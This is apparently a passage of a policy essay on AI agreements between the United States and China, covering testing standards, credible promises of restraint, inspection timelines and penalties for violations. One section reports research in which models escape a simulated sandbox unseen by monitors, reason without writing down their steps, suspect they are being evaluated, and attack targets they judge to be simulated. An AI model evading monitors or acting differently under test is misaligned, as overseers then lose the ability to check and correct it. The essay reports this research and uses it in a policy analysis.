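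Testing also needs its own standard. If the fake accounts had targeted a Chinese power company, Beijing would have traced the attack to a British government laboratory. UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and it resumed most of the work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

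### Where agreement exists

Experts from rival countries already agree on much of what needs testing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, July 2026) sets out shared priorities for safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. A companion report lists ten principles for managing AI agents. Several match the parts of controllability in the table, including interruptibility, human oversight and "least privilege" (giving an agent only the access its task requires).

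The Singapore Consensus reflects its contributors' own views, not those of their employers or governments. It describes itself as a scientific document rather than a policy one, and warns that practices for some of the principles are much less mature than for others. Negotiators could take their list of subjects from it, but they would still have to agree on what results would count as passing.

Chinese officials have endorsed the general aim. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published that September, made preventing loss of control one of its principles, although the framework is guidance and not law. Chinese officials also use "controllable" for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and may call a chip controllable simply because it was made in China, so a treaty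 would have to define the word.

On the American side, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose name refers to AI in general, on 29 September 2026. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. National institutes have begun to align their methods, but mostly between friendly countries. In May 2026, UK AISI announced an agreement to work with Australia's institute on good testing practice, and a joint statement with Germany followed in June. Bessent's plan for the United States and China to share testing methods would extend this cooperation to a rival.

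The experts also agree that models are becoming harder to test for safety. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and more than 30 countries support, warned in February 2026 that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use. By July, the Singapore Consensus was describing AI that undermines its overseers' control as a major practical challenge to safety testing.

### How far tests can be trusted

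Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) predicted that this kind of oversight would erode. The follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), found that many of the properties this oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than expected.

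凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model could only solve problems that would take such a student six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot detect what the model works out without writing it down.

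The researchers also had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, a sealed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the most weakly guarded sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. The Mythos model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64 percent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of its runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that takes long reasoning or is hard to hide.

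The most awkward finding for a treaty is that models can suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. That figure doesn't show whether the model acted on the suspicion. Anthropic's own figure, quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), is closer to what a treaty needs. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, signs inside the model linked awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But, as cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

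An example shows why the size of that effect matters. Suppose a foreign government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model would disobey in real use. Suppose also that an obedient model always passes the test, and that a disobedient model that does not detect the test passes one time in ten.

| How often a disobedient model spots the test and behaves well | Government's estimate after a pass |
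|---|---|
| Never | 2.4% |
| 43% of the time | 10.9% |
| 96% of the time | 19.4% |

In the last row, the government has learned almost nothing. All the numbers except the two percentages are invented, and the last row assumes the worst case, in which a model that suspects it is being tested always behaves better. But a rival that is already suspicious might well make the same assumption.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the July incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in other companies' models and recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it thought nobody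 real was involved. A standard could therefore let a failed test block a model without treating a pass as enough to approve one.

Looking inside a model might eventually get around the problem of staged good behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool with two halves. One turns a snapshot of a model's internal activity into text, and the other tries to rebuild the snapshot from that text alone. Both are trained to make the rebuild accurate, so the text has to carry real information, but the training doesn't directly reward honesty or clarity. The tool revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

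Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, once aimed to understand them fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favours work that can improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text already support Anthropic's monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A rival government has even less reason to rely on them. It would also need access to the model's internals, which the owner has strong reasons to refuse, so the tools would have to run in a sealed facility like those proposed for checking training runs.

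### Whose verdict would count

Developers already write long arguments that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from separate claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that existing safeguards would probably limit harm from the faults Anthropic knows about. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Dividing a safety case into separate claims could suit a treaty, because examiners from the other side could challenge them one at a time.

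The conclusion is still a judgement by the company that benefits from it. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because of the summer's incidents. It is reassuring that bad news changed the rating. But there is no agreed method for turning evidence into a rating, so Beijing could read the same document and rate the risk as high.

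Outside reviewers have not had the independence that a foreign government would expect. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company now plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk staff. That would improve oversight domestically, but for a treaty, at least some evaluators would have to come from countries that the rival trusts, and the company could have no veto over what they report to the treaty body.

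### How control affects the motives for attack

If governments solved these problems and could prove that their AI was under control, an attack might become less likely.

1. A government fears that a rival's AI will escape control and harm its own country.
2. This fear is part of its reason for attacking the rival's programme.
3. Controllability standards make an escape less likely.
4. The government can confirm that the rival meets them.
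5. Its reason to attack therefore weakens.

The opposing case starts from the fear of domination.

1. A government fears that a rival will use its AI to dominate others.
2. The rival's leaders would hesitate to use a system that might disobey them.
3. The standards make the system more obedient.
4. The rival's leaders therefore hesitate less, and the government knows this.
5. Its reason to attack therefore grows.

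The test results suggest that the first argument is weakest at its fourth premise. The second argument depends on how much a standard adds. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make AI follow instructions, because customers will not pay for a system that doesn't, so a treaty might do little to make AI more obedient. But certification would give the rival's generals grounds to rely on the system, whereas they might not have believed the company's own claims.

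The nuclear comparison is only partly reassuring. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) treat the locks that stop anyone from detonating a warhead without a secret code as a trade-off between safety and military capability, since needing a code makes the weapon a little less ready. Obedience in an AI system involves no such trade-off, because it makes the system both safer and a better weapon.

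The two fears can be put into one sum. Let e be the chance that the rival's AI escapes, and u the chance that its owner would use it to dominate others if it stayed under control. With L₁ for the loss from an escape and L₂ for the loss from domination, the government expects to lose

e × L₁ + (1 − e) × u × L₂

Under the rule of thumb for attacks, it attacks if this loss times s, the chance that a strike works, exceeds the cost K. The results below use invented values of 100 for both losses, 0.2 for s and 10 for K.

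| Situation | e | u | Expected loss | Loss a strike would avert | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 0.30 | 0.2 | 44 | 8.8 | No |
| Standard, and the owner is no bolder | 0.05 | 0.2 | 24 | 4.8 | No |
| Standard, and the owner is much bolder | 0.05 | 0.5 | 52.5 | 10.5 | Yes |

If u stays the same, better control lowers the expected loss whenever L₁ is greater than u × L₂. A government that thinks an escape would be at least as bad as domination therefore gains from its rival's safety work, unless that work makes the rival bolder. In this example, the standard leaves the government worse off only if u rises from 20 percent to more than 41 percent.

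A government that dismisses escape as science fiction might put L₁ at 10 instead of 100, in which case the same standard would raise its expected loss from 17 to 19.5, even with u unchanged. Controllability standards will therefore reassure Beijing or Washington most if its leaders already take loss of control seriously. If they don't, a joint scientific assessment may have to come first.

The parts of controllability also affect the two fears differently, so negotiators can choose which to emphasise.

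| Part | Fear of escape | Fear of domination |
|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions | Falls | Rises most, since the system becomes a more usable weapon |
| Accepts correction | Falls | Rises somewhat, since the owner can fix a weapon that misfires |
| Can be stopped | Falls | Changes little, and could fall if other states could also stop the system |
| Does not deceive its overseers | Falls | Rises somewhat, since commanders can trust its reports |
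| Cannot be stolen | Falls, since careless thieves cannot run a copy | Rises, since a rival can no longer catch up by spying |

Shutdown looks like the best starting point for shared standards, because it is the easiest part of controllability to prove and adds the least to the owner's power. Obedience is harder to offer as reassurance unless the owner also accepts limits on how it uses the system. The next section considers how believable promises to keep to such limits can be.

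### Who gains from shared safety methods

If an American laboratory found a better way to keep AI under control, the US government would have to decide whether to share it with China. The Singapore Consensus argues that sharing many safety research findings benefits every party and gives up little or no competitive advantage, though it makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. That seems right for test designs, incident reports and ways of sealing off a test site, but it is much less clear for training methods. A method that makes a model follow complicated orders reliably also makes it more useful, so sharing it would help whoever is behind to catch up.

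The leader can still gain from sharing, because a disaster in the laggard's laboratory could harm the leader too. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, two hostile states race to deploy a risky technology, and each can deploy early or wait until it understands the technology better. A laggard that is far behind tends to wait, because it would be unlikely to win even by cutting corners. A laggard that is fairly close and very hostile is willing to gamble, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. Helping such a rival with safety may therefore protect the leader, even if it reduces the leader's advantage. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* offers some support from human behaviour, finding that unsafe choices could persist even when players ran a substantial personal risk, because playing safe depended on what others did.

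The leader could also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries. Both sides can prefer to keep the pact even without enforcement. But when the rewards for being first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large. A plausible reason is that a laggard close behind would rather try to win, while a leader far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries. If the American lead is about six months, China may be too close behind to accept such a pact.

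### When safer AI encourages racing

Safer technology can also make states take more risks, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In their model, a state can deploy a cautious version of a technology or a more powerful and more dangerous one. Safety research makes both versions less dangerous, but this can tempt the state to switch to the powerful one.

Suppose the cautious version gives a state a 50 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, while the bold version gives it 70 percent and 10 percent. If winning is worth 100 and a disaster is worth minus 300, the cautious version has an expected value of 47 and the bold one 40, so the state chooses the cautious version. If research then halves both risks of disaster, the cautious version is worth 48.5 and the bold one 55. The state switches to the bold version, and the chance of disaster rises from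 1 percent to 5 percent. Research would have to cut the bold version's original risk by more than 90 percent to make it safer than the cautious version was at the start.

If the two states are more hostile and winning is worth 200, the state chooses the bold version from the beginning (110 against 97). Halving the danger then simply lowers the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 5 percent. This matches Stafford and colleagues' finding that safety improvements are more likely to reduce the overall danger between bitter enemies, who are already taking the worst risks. Small improvements may increase the danger between moderate rivals.

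The same thing can happen in the race modelled by Abraham and colleagues. If a safety standard reduced the shared harm of haste from 25 to 10, mutual caution would no longer be stable, and each country's payoff would fall from 60 to 50. But if the countries were already racing, the standard would raise each country's payoff from 35 to 50. Faster racing would also speed up the shift in power and so strengthen the motive for a preventive attack.

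Gan models competing companies and finds that safety effort cannot replace a limit on speed. In the model's illustrative worst case, three companies race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Requiring each company to devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, up from 5 percent, lowers that chance to 53.6 percent. A common rule that stretches the period to 69 months lowers it to 4.1 percent. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, and the model covers companies, which, unlike states, do not fear invasion. Gan concludes that the White House accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

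States that are already racing to develop frontier AI should therefore share safety methods quickly. States that are holding back would do better to put the safety standard and a limit on the pace of development in the same agreement, so that neither side can treat a safer system as a reason to speed up.

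## Making a leading state's promises believable

Even if inspectors could examine every American data centre, China might still fear what the US government would do with the AI inside. Inspectors can learn what a leading state has built, but little about how its future governments will use it. To ease that fear, the leading state would have to promise not to crush its rivals and give them a reason to believe the promise.

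Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might make its promises believable. They define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as a policy of not trampling even when it would be easy. Because this definition is narrow, a United States that kept such a promise could still defend Taiwan or pull further ahead in AI, so China would still have some reasons to worry.

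### Why a sincere promise may not last

Patell and Guest split the leader's commitment problem into two parts. The "power-shift problem" is that a promise made today has to bind a much stronger state later. Once AI had multiplied the US economy, a fine that would hurt the country now might seem trivial, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

The "type-shift problem" is that intentions change. Elections bring in new leaders, and the same officials may want more once dominance is within reach. A rival could therefore believe everything the present government says and still attack.

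In Patell and Guest's model, the rival holds back only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the cost of attacking divided by the loss from being trampled. With invented values of 10 for the cost and 100 for the loss, the limit is 10 percent. If each new administration had a 5 percent chance of turning aggressive, the chance over three administrations would be 14 percent, and the rival would attack. The limit is this low because an attack always works in the model. If it worked only 30 percent of the time, the limit would rise to 33 percent under the rule of thumb used earlier.

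### Four ways to put a cost behind a promise

A government can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of "costly signal".

| Signal | When the leader pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | The president publicly vows never to use AI against another country's sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The government pays for a large research project on making AI follow rules of restraint |
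| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The government commits to funding that research every year |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | The United States places valuable chips under another country's control |

Suppose an aggressive leading state would gain 200 by dominating its rival, a restrained one would gain nothing, and either would lose 10 in a preventive war. The rival does not know which kind of state it faces. A restrained state would spend up to 10 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would spend up to 210, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance to gain 200. The rival therefore learns nothing from seeing the leading state incur a sunk cost, whether all at once or in instalments.

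Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they make trampling less profitable. If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 200, even an aggressive leading state will keep it, so the rival doesn't need to know the leading state's character. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Patell and Guest think the damage to its reputation would still hurt the United States, but probably not enough.

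### Taking the option away

A leader could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". It might build AI that lacks the most threatening abilities, such as designing new superweapons, or AI that has them but refuses to use them even when its owner asks. A rival certain of such a guarantee would have nothing to fear from the leader's AI.

Nobody knows how a leading state could guarantee to a rival that its AI will not help build weapons. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse. The rival would also have to be sure that no secret, unrestricted system existed. Even a restricted model could contribute to ordinary research that later produced a weapon, or help build a successor without the restrictions.

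Solving the succession problem would require each generation of AI to pass its limits on to the next and resist attempts to remove them. That resistance would conflict with a controllability standard, which would require developers to be able to correct their systems, so a guarantee against domination could make loss of control more likely. Rendall and colleagues think AGI itself might help in making binding commitments, but this help could come too late, since the danger of a preventive attack may be greatest before AGI arrives.

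### What the United States could do

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Some could begin now, while others need inventions that may never arrive.

| Measure | Does the technology exist? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks about how the United States would use AI | Yes | Words cost little |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Yes | They can leave or change their minds |
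| Giving Congress more say over first strikes and secret weapons | Yes | New rules could suggest that such weapons are coming |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications | Yes for the text, no for guaranteed obedience to it | The owner can retrain the model |
| Chips that block dangerous AI abilities | No, and it may take several years | General research skill could still lead to weapons |
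| Placing chips in another country as a deposit | Mostly | The leader might take them back by force |
| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks | No, though simple geographic limits are easier | Either side might fool the sensors |
| Automatic damage to the leader's own systems if it strikes first | No | A false alarm could punish an innocent state |

A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer wants its AI to behave. Developers could add the principle of sovereignty, which the United States has already accepted in the UN Charter, to their specifications. The government could also limit who may use unrestricted copies of the AI and require a public process for changing the specification. An aggressive president could get around these measures, but it would be harder to do so quietly.

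These rules would need to cover private companies. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power, so the Chinese government may not distinguish much between a company's AI and the US military's.

Congress already has some control over war, but presidents have found ways around it. In 2011, for example, the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits unauthorised fighting to 60 days. Patell and Guest warn that new laws would need careful wording. One earlier bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might have missed an AI-enabled first strike that involved no soldiers and was over in an hour.

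The chip deposit is the most developed of the speculative ideas. The United States would keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it tried to overpower a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A deposit of money would be less useful, because the United States would eventually want it back and could attack once repaid. It could leave the chips in place indefinitely. It might try to recapture them, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

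Nobody knows how large the deposit should be. Chips worth a fortune today might be worth little to a country with superintelligence. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things AI could not make more of, such as prized historical artefacts.

Automatic penalties have a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Restoring sanctions is a legal step that governments can reverse, whereas a mechanism that destroyed data centres would leave no time to correct a mistake. An enemy might also try to trigger it with faked evidence.

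### When rivals might believe the promise

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States will find it very hard to make a promise of restraint credible if rivals are sure that it will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it to dominate them. The promise is easier to make credible if rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it this way. The promise also doesn't have to be permanent if the rival expects to catch up.

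Under the rule of thumb, these doubts reduce how reassuring the promise has to be. With the same values as before, if American dominance is certain, the promise has to convince the rival that the chance of the United States abusing it is at most 33 percent. If the rival instead sees a 70 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, the promise only has to bring the perceived chance of abuse below about 60 percent.

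If disclosure and inspection removed the rival's doubts about American capabilities, they would also make the American promise harder to believe. A leading state should therefore start showing restraint before anyone has evidence that it is about to dominate.

### Keeping AI capabilities balanced

States could avoid needing such a promise by preventing anyone from gaining a decisive advantage, an approach Patell and Guest associate with Hendrycks and colleagues. If the United States and China stayed roughly level, neither would have to trust the other with overwhelming power.

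Governments disagree about how to keep the balance of power fairly. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance is coercive, while a threat to sabotage that bid helps preserve the balance. The next section covers such threats. The leading state could take a gentler approach by slowing down or, once the technology exists, using chips that verifiably limit how far ahead its models can get.

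A balance of power between rival states would address the power-shift problem more directly than any promise, but the leader would have to give up its lead. Governments would also struggle to tell when they were level, and a close race can make both sides reckless, so a balance would be safer with a shared limit on the speed of AI development.

### Sharing access and profits

A leader could instead keep its lead and give its rival a share of the benefits. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", a treaty rule that would redistribute the profits from AGI. In Tan's model, an equal split removes the incentive to deploy early.

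In the earlier invented example for this model, a state did 70 better by deploying an unsafe system first than by letting its rival do so, because the winner kept a prize worth 100. If both states received half the prize whoever deployed first, deploying would be worth −50 and letting the rival deploy −40, so neither would have a reason to rush. Giving the second state about 44 percent of the prize would be enough to remove that reason.

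The result might not hold for military attacks. A state that fears for its survival may not care much about lost profits. It also has to believe that the leader will still pay after becoming far stronger, which is the original commitment problem.

Karl Mueller's partial answer, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is that rewards tend to work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scenario in which such rewards might be used. An American company builds AI that can do almost all remote work, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war. The two governments agree to slow American development, with most of the monitoring in the United States. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains.

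Regular access to older models would fit Mueller's advice, because China would lose future deliveries if it attacked. But Mueller also warns that sharing technology can make a rival better at attacking. Sharing medical discoveries or income would carry less of that risk than sharing a model that can find weaknesses in computer networks.

The leading state could share decisions as well as benefits. Belfield argues that bringing allies into an American frontier project could reassure China, because one national leader would find it harder to order a surprise attack in secret. Such a project might also look like a stronger rival, but Mueller thinks even a group without China might reassure Beijing if Beijing expected the allies to restrain Washington. That seems plausible only if the allies can block a decision. Britain and Canada helped with the American atomic bomb project, but after the war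 the United States denied them access to the weapon.

### Making states harder to overwhelm

States can also rely less on a rival's promises if they prepare to withstand a broken one. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He accepts that they trust each other too little for this to be enough, so he also proposes better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling decisively behind and, above all, resilience. Governments would disperse and protect AI facilities, strengthen cyber defences and prepare essential services to keep working through an attack.

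Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. On that view, no single breakthrough would let one state dominate the others, and governments would have time to improve their defences. An intelligence explosion would undermine the assumption of gradual progress, although strong defences would still be useful.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes something similar. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces. The strategy doesn't aim to win the race or to slow it, so it doesn't depend on China's agreement.

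Better defences against AI-enabled weapons make domination less likely and less damaging, so a rival has less reason to attack. But as Mueller points out, a leader may reassure others by leaving itself open to punishment. If it makes its data centres almost impossible to damage while its rival remains exposed, the rival loses a way to enforce the leader's promises and may attack before the protection is complete. It would be safer for the weaker side's defences to improve first, or for both sides' defences to improve together.

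### Whether reassurance concedes too much

Some Americans would object that the United States should not make concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that restraint would serve American interests, because a preventive war with a near-equal power would do the United States enormous harm even if it won. They point out that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

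The reply is convincing for measures that require little sacrifice. If a war would harm the United States 500 times as much as a measure would, the measure is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of war by more than 0.2 percentage points. The reply is much weaker for a huge deposit of chips abroad or weapons that might fail to fire, particularly if RAND is right that the risk of preventive war is low.

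Patell and Guest also acknowledge that a country able to bind itself may face demands to promise more. China might ask for a commitment on Taiwan, for example. They suggest concentrating on methods that suit reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. A line in a model specification can be limited to meeting such a demand, but a rival could try to attach almost any condition to a deposit of chips.

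## Answering a suspected violation

Even if two rivals accept inspections and exchange promises, one will eventually see something that looks like cheating. It may then have only weeks to choose between asking questions, imposing a penalty and attacking. If the agreement already sets out the next steps, a frightened government has an alternative to attacking.

### From an alarm to a penalty

For frontier AI, the route from suspicion to punishment could have five stages:

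1. Monitors or spies raise an alarm, for instance because thousands of chips are missing from the register.
2. The worried government privately asks the other to explain.
3. If the explanation is unconvincing, inspectors visit the suspected site at short notice. Treaties call this a challenge inspection.
4. A body that both governments accept decides whether there was a violation.
5. The members impose a penalty.

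The private query comes early because many alarms have innocent causes, and leaders find it hard to withdraw a public accusation. The US-China incident channel could carry such queries once it works.

MIRI's draft treaty sets deadlines for some of these stages. Scher and colleagues would give the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a query and five days to explain. They adapted the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days, and they think even five may be too long for AI. If the explanation didn't resolve the concern, the Executive Council could call a challenge inspection, and the accused government would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member state could watch the site and search anyone who left. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

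The United States and China could each use their veto on the council to block an inspection of themselves, which could defeat the whole procedure. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A council of two cannot copy that rule, but it could let each side demand inspections without a vote, up to the yearly limit of 20, which would then protect honest states from harassment.

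### Acting before it is too late

Breakout time is the time between the start of a violation and the point at which it can no longer be undone. An agreement can stop secret cheating only if

detection time + response time < breakout time

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. On 1 March a state secretly starts one that will take 100 days on 29,000 H100 chips. Once the run ends, the state could hide copies of the model, so the breakout time is 100 days. The timeline below uses the MIRI draft's deadlines where they exist and invented dates elsewhere.

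| Date | Day of the run | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The hidden run starts |
| 20 April | 50 | Auditors find chips missing, an informant names a warehouse, and the rival sends a private query |
| 25 April | 55 | The deadline for an explanation passes without a convincing one |
| 28 April | 58 | The council calls a challenge inspection |
| 29 April | 59 | Inspectors enter the warehouse |
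| 10 May | 70 | The council finds a violation and orders the state to switch off the chips |
| 9 June | 100 | The run finishes if nobody has stopped it |

Detection takes 50 days and the response 20, which leaves 30 days to make the cheater comply. If the alarm had come after 20 May, the finding would have come too late. With 87,000 chips, the cheater would have finished around 3 April, more than two weeks before the alarm.

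If models become dangerous only at 10^27 FLOP, a limit of 10^26 FLOP gives inspectors far more time, because the same 29,000 chips would need about 1,000 days to train a dangerous model. States could lengthen the breakout time further by destroying their AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a cheater might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they prefer keeping the chips so that people can keep using existing AI.

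The time available to respond to a violation can shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which a country six months behind the leader might secretly continue developing AI. That country gets 81 percent of its early progress by picking up the leader's methods. Once the leader stops, there is less to pick up, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. If it starts two years into the pause, the follower could catch up in 5.74 months.

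In Gan's example, the agreement is no longer worth the cost of monitoring it once catching up takes less than 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If the countries also commit to matching, verified safety research, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. It lasts 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, and never works if monitoring costs twice as much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US-China pause of five years, longer than any of these. The figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but if a pause lets chip stocks grow, inspections would need to get faster every year.

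Gan also finds that cheating is harder to respond to when the follower has as much compute as the leader. Such a follower could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So a balance of power eases the fear of domination but may leave less time to respond to a breach.

A state can also break out openly, by withdrawing from the agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt site would take 12 months. If a state had to give only four months' notice, it might have a new data centre ready on the day its obligations ended. The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that time, but a state leaving to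 build superintelligence would have a strong reason not to comply.

### Why one alarm should not trigger force

Suppose that 5 percent of states cheat in a given year, and that a monitor catches 90 percent of cheats but wrongly flags 10 percent of honest states. In 1,000 yearly checks, the monitor would flag 45 of the 50 cheats and 95 of the 950 honest states. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32 percent, would be correct.

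A second check can change the estimated chance of cheating a great deal. If it is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first check's, it would flag about 40 of the 45 cheats and nine or ten of the 95 honest states. A state flagged by both checks would then have an 81 percent chance of being a cheat. If the second check found nothing, the chance would fall back to 5 percent.

How a government reads an alarm also depends on how far it trusted its rival beforehand.

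| Chance of cheating before any alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 45% |
| 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 20% | 69% | 95% |

Two governments with the same evidence could therefore reach very different conclusions. A year of clean inspections lowers the figure in the first column, which makes a later alarm less dangerous.

The checks have to be independent, but in practice they often won't be. A satellite analyst and a chip auditor may both suspect a site because it is a secret military base. If half of the honest states that failed the first check also failed the second, only 46 percent of the states that failed both would be cheating. An inspection inside the building is therefore a better second check than another agency's reading of the same photographs.

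If the accused state refuses an inspection, the refusal is further evidence of cheating, but honest states may also refuse in order to protect secrets. Suppose that after a first alarm, 80 percent of cheating states and 20 percent of honest states would refuse. A refusal would then raise the chance of cheating from 32 to 65 percent, leaving about a one-in-three chance that the state was honest.

In the earlier example of a declaration that provokes an attack, a rival gains from attacking only if the chance of domination is above one in three. After one alarm, that chance is at most 32 percent, even if every successful cheat would dominate. After two alarms, it could be as high as 81 percent. Confirmation protects honest states from a mistaken attack, but it also gives the rival of a real cheat a stronger reason to strike. A peaceful penalty therefore has to be ready when a violation is confirmed.

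Waiting for confirmation also lets more cheats escape. A single check catches 90 percent of them, but requiring two checks to agree catches only 81 percent. If a state would gain 100 by cheating successfully, a penalty of just over 11 would deter it if one alarm were enough to convict, but the penalty would have to be about 24 if conviction required two.

### Choosing a penalty

The best penalty would take effect before the breakout and be reversible if the finding turned out to be wrong. No available penalty clearly does well on both criteria.

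| Penalty | How soon it could work | Can states reverse it? | Likely effect on the risk of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inspection | Days, if the accused cooperates | Yes | Lowers it, since each side learns more before acting |
| Remote shutdown of chips | Hours, but only for chips built with the necessary locks | Yes | Lowers it if both sides hold the keys |
| Loss of chip or market access | Months or years, because installed chips keep running | Mostly | May raise it if the accused expects to fall behind |
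| Wider economic sanctions | Months or years | Mostly | May raise it, for the same reason |
| The rival resumes its own AI development | Immediately, though it doesn't stop the cheat | Partly | Reduces the gain from cheating but restarts the race |
| Sabotage | Uncertain | Only some of the damage | Raises it, especially if the victim expects more |
| Military force | Hours or days for known sites | No | Is itself the attack the regime was meant to prevent |

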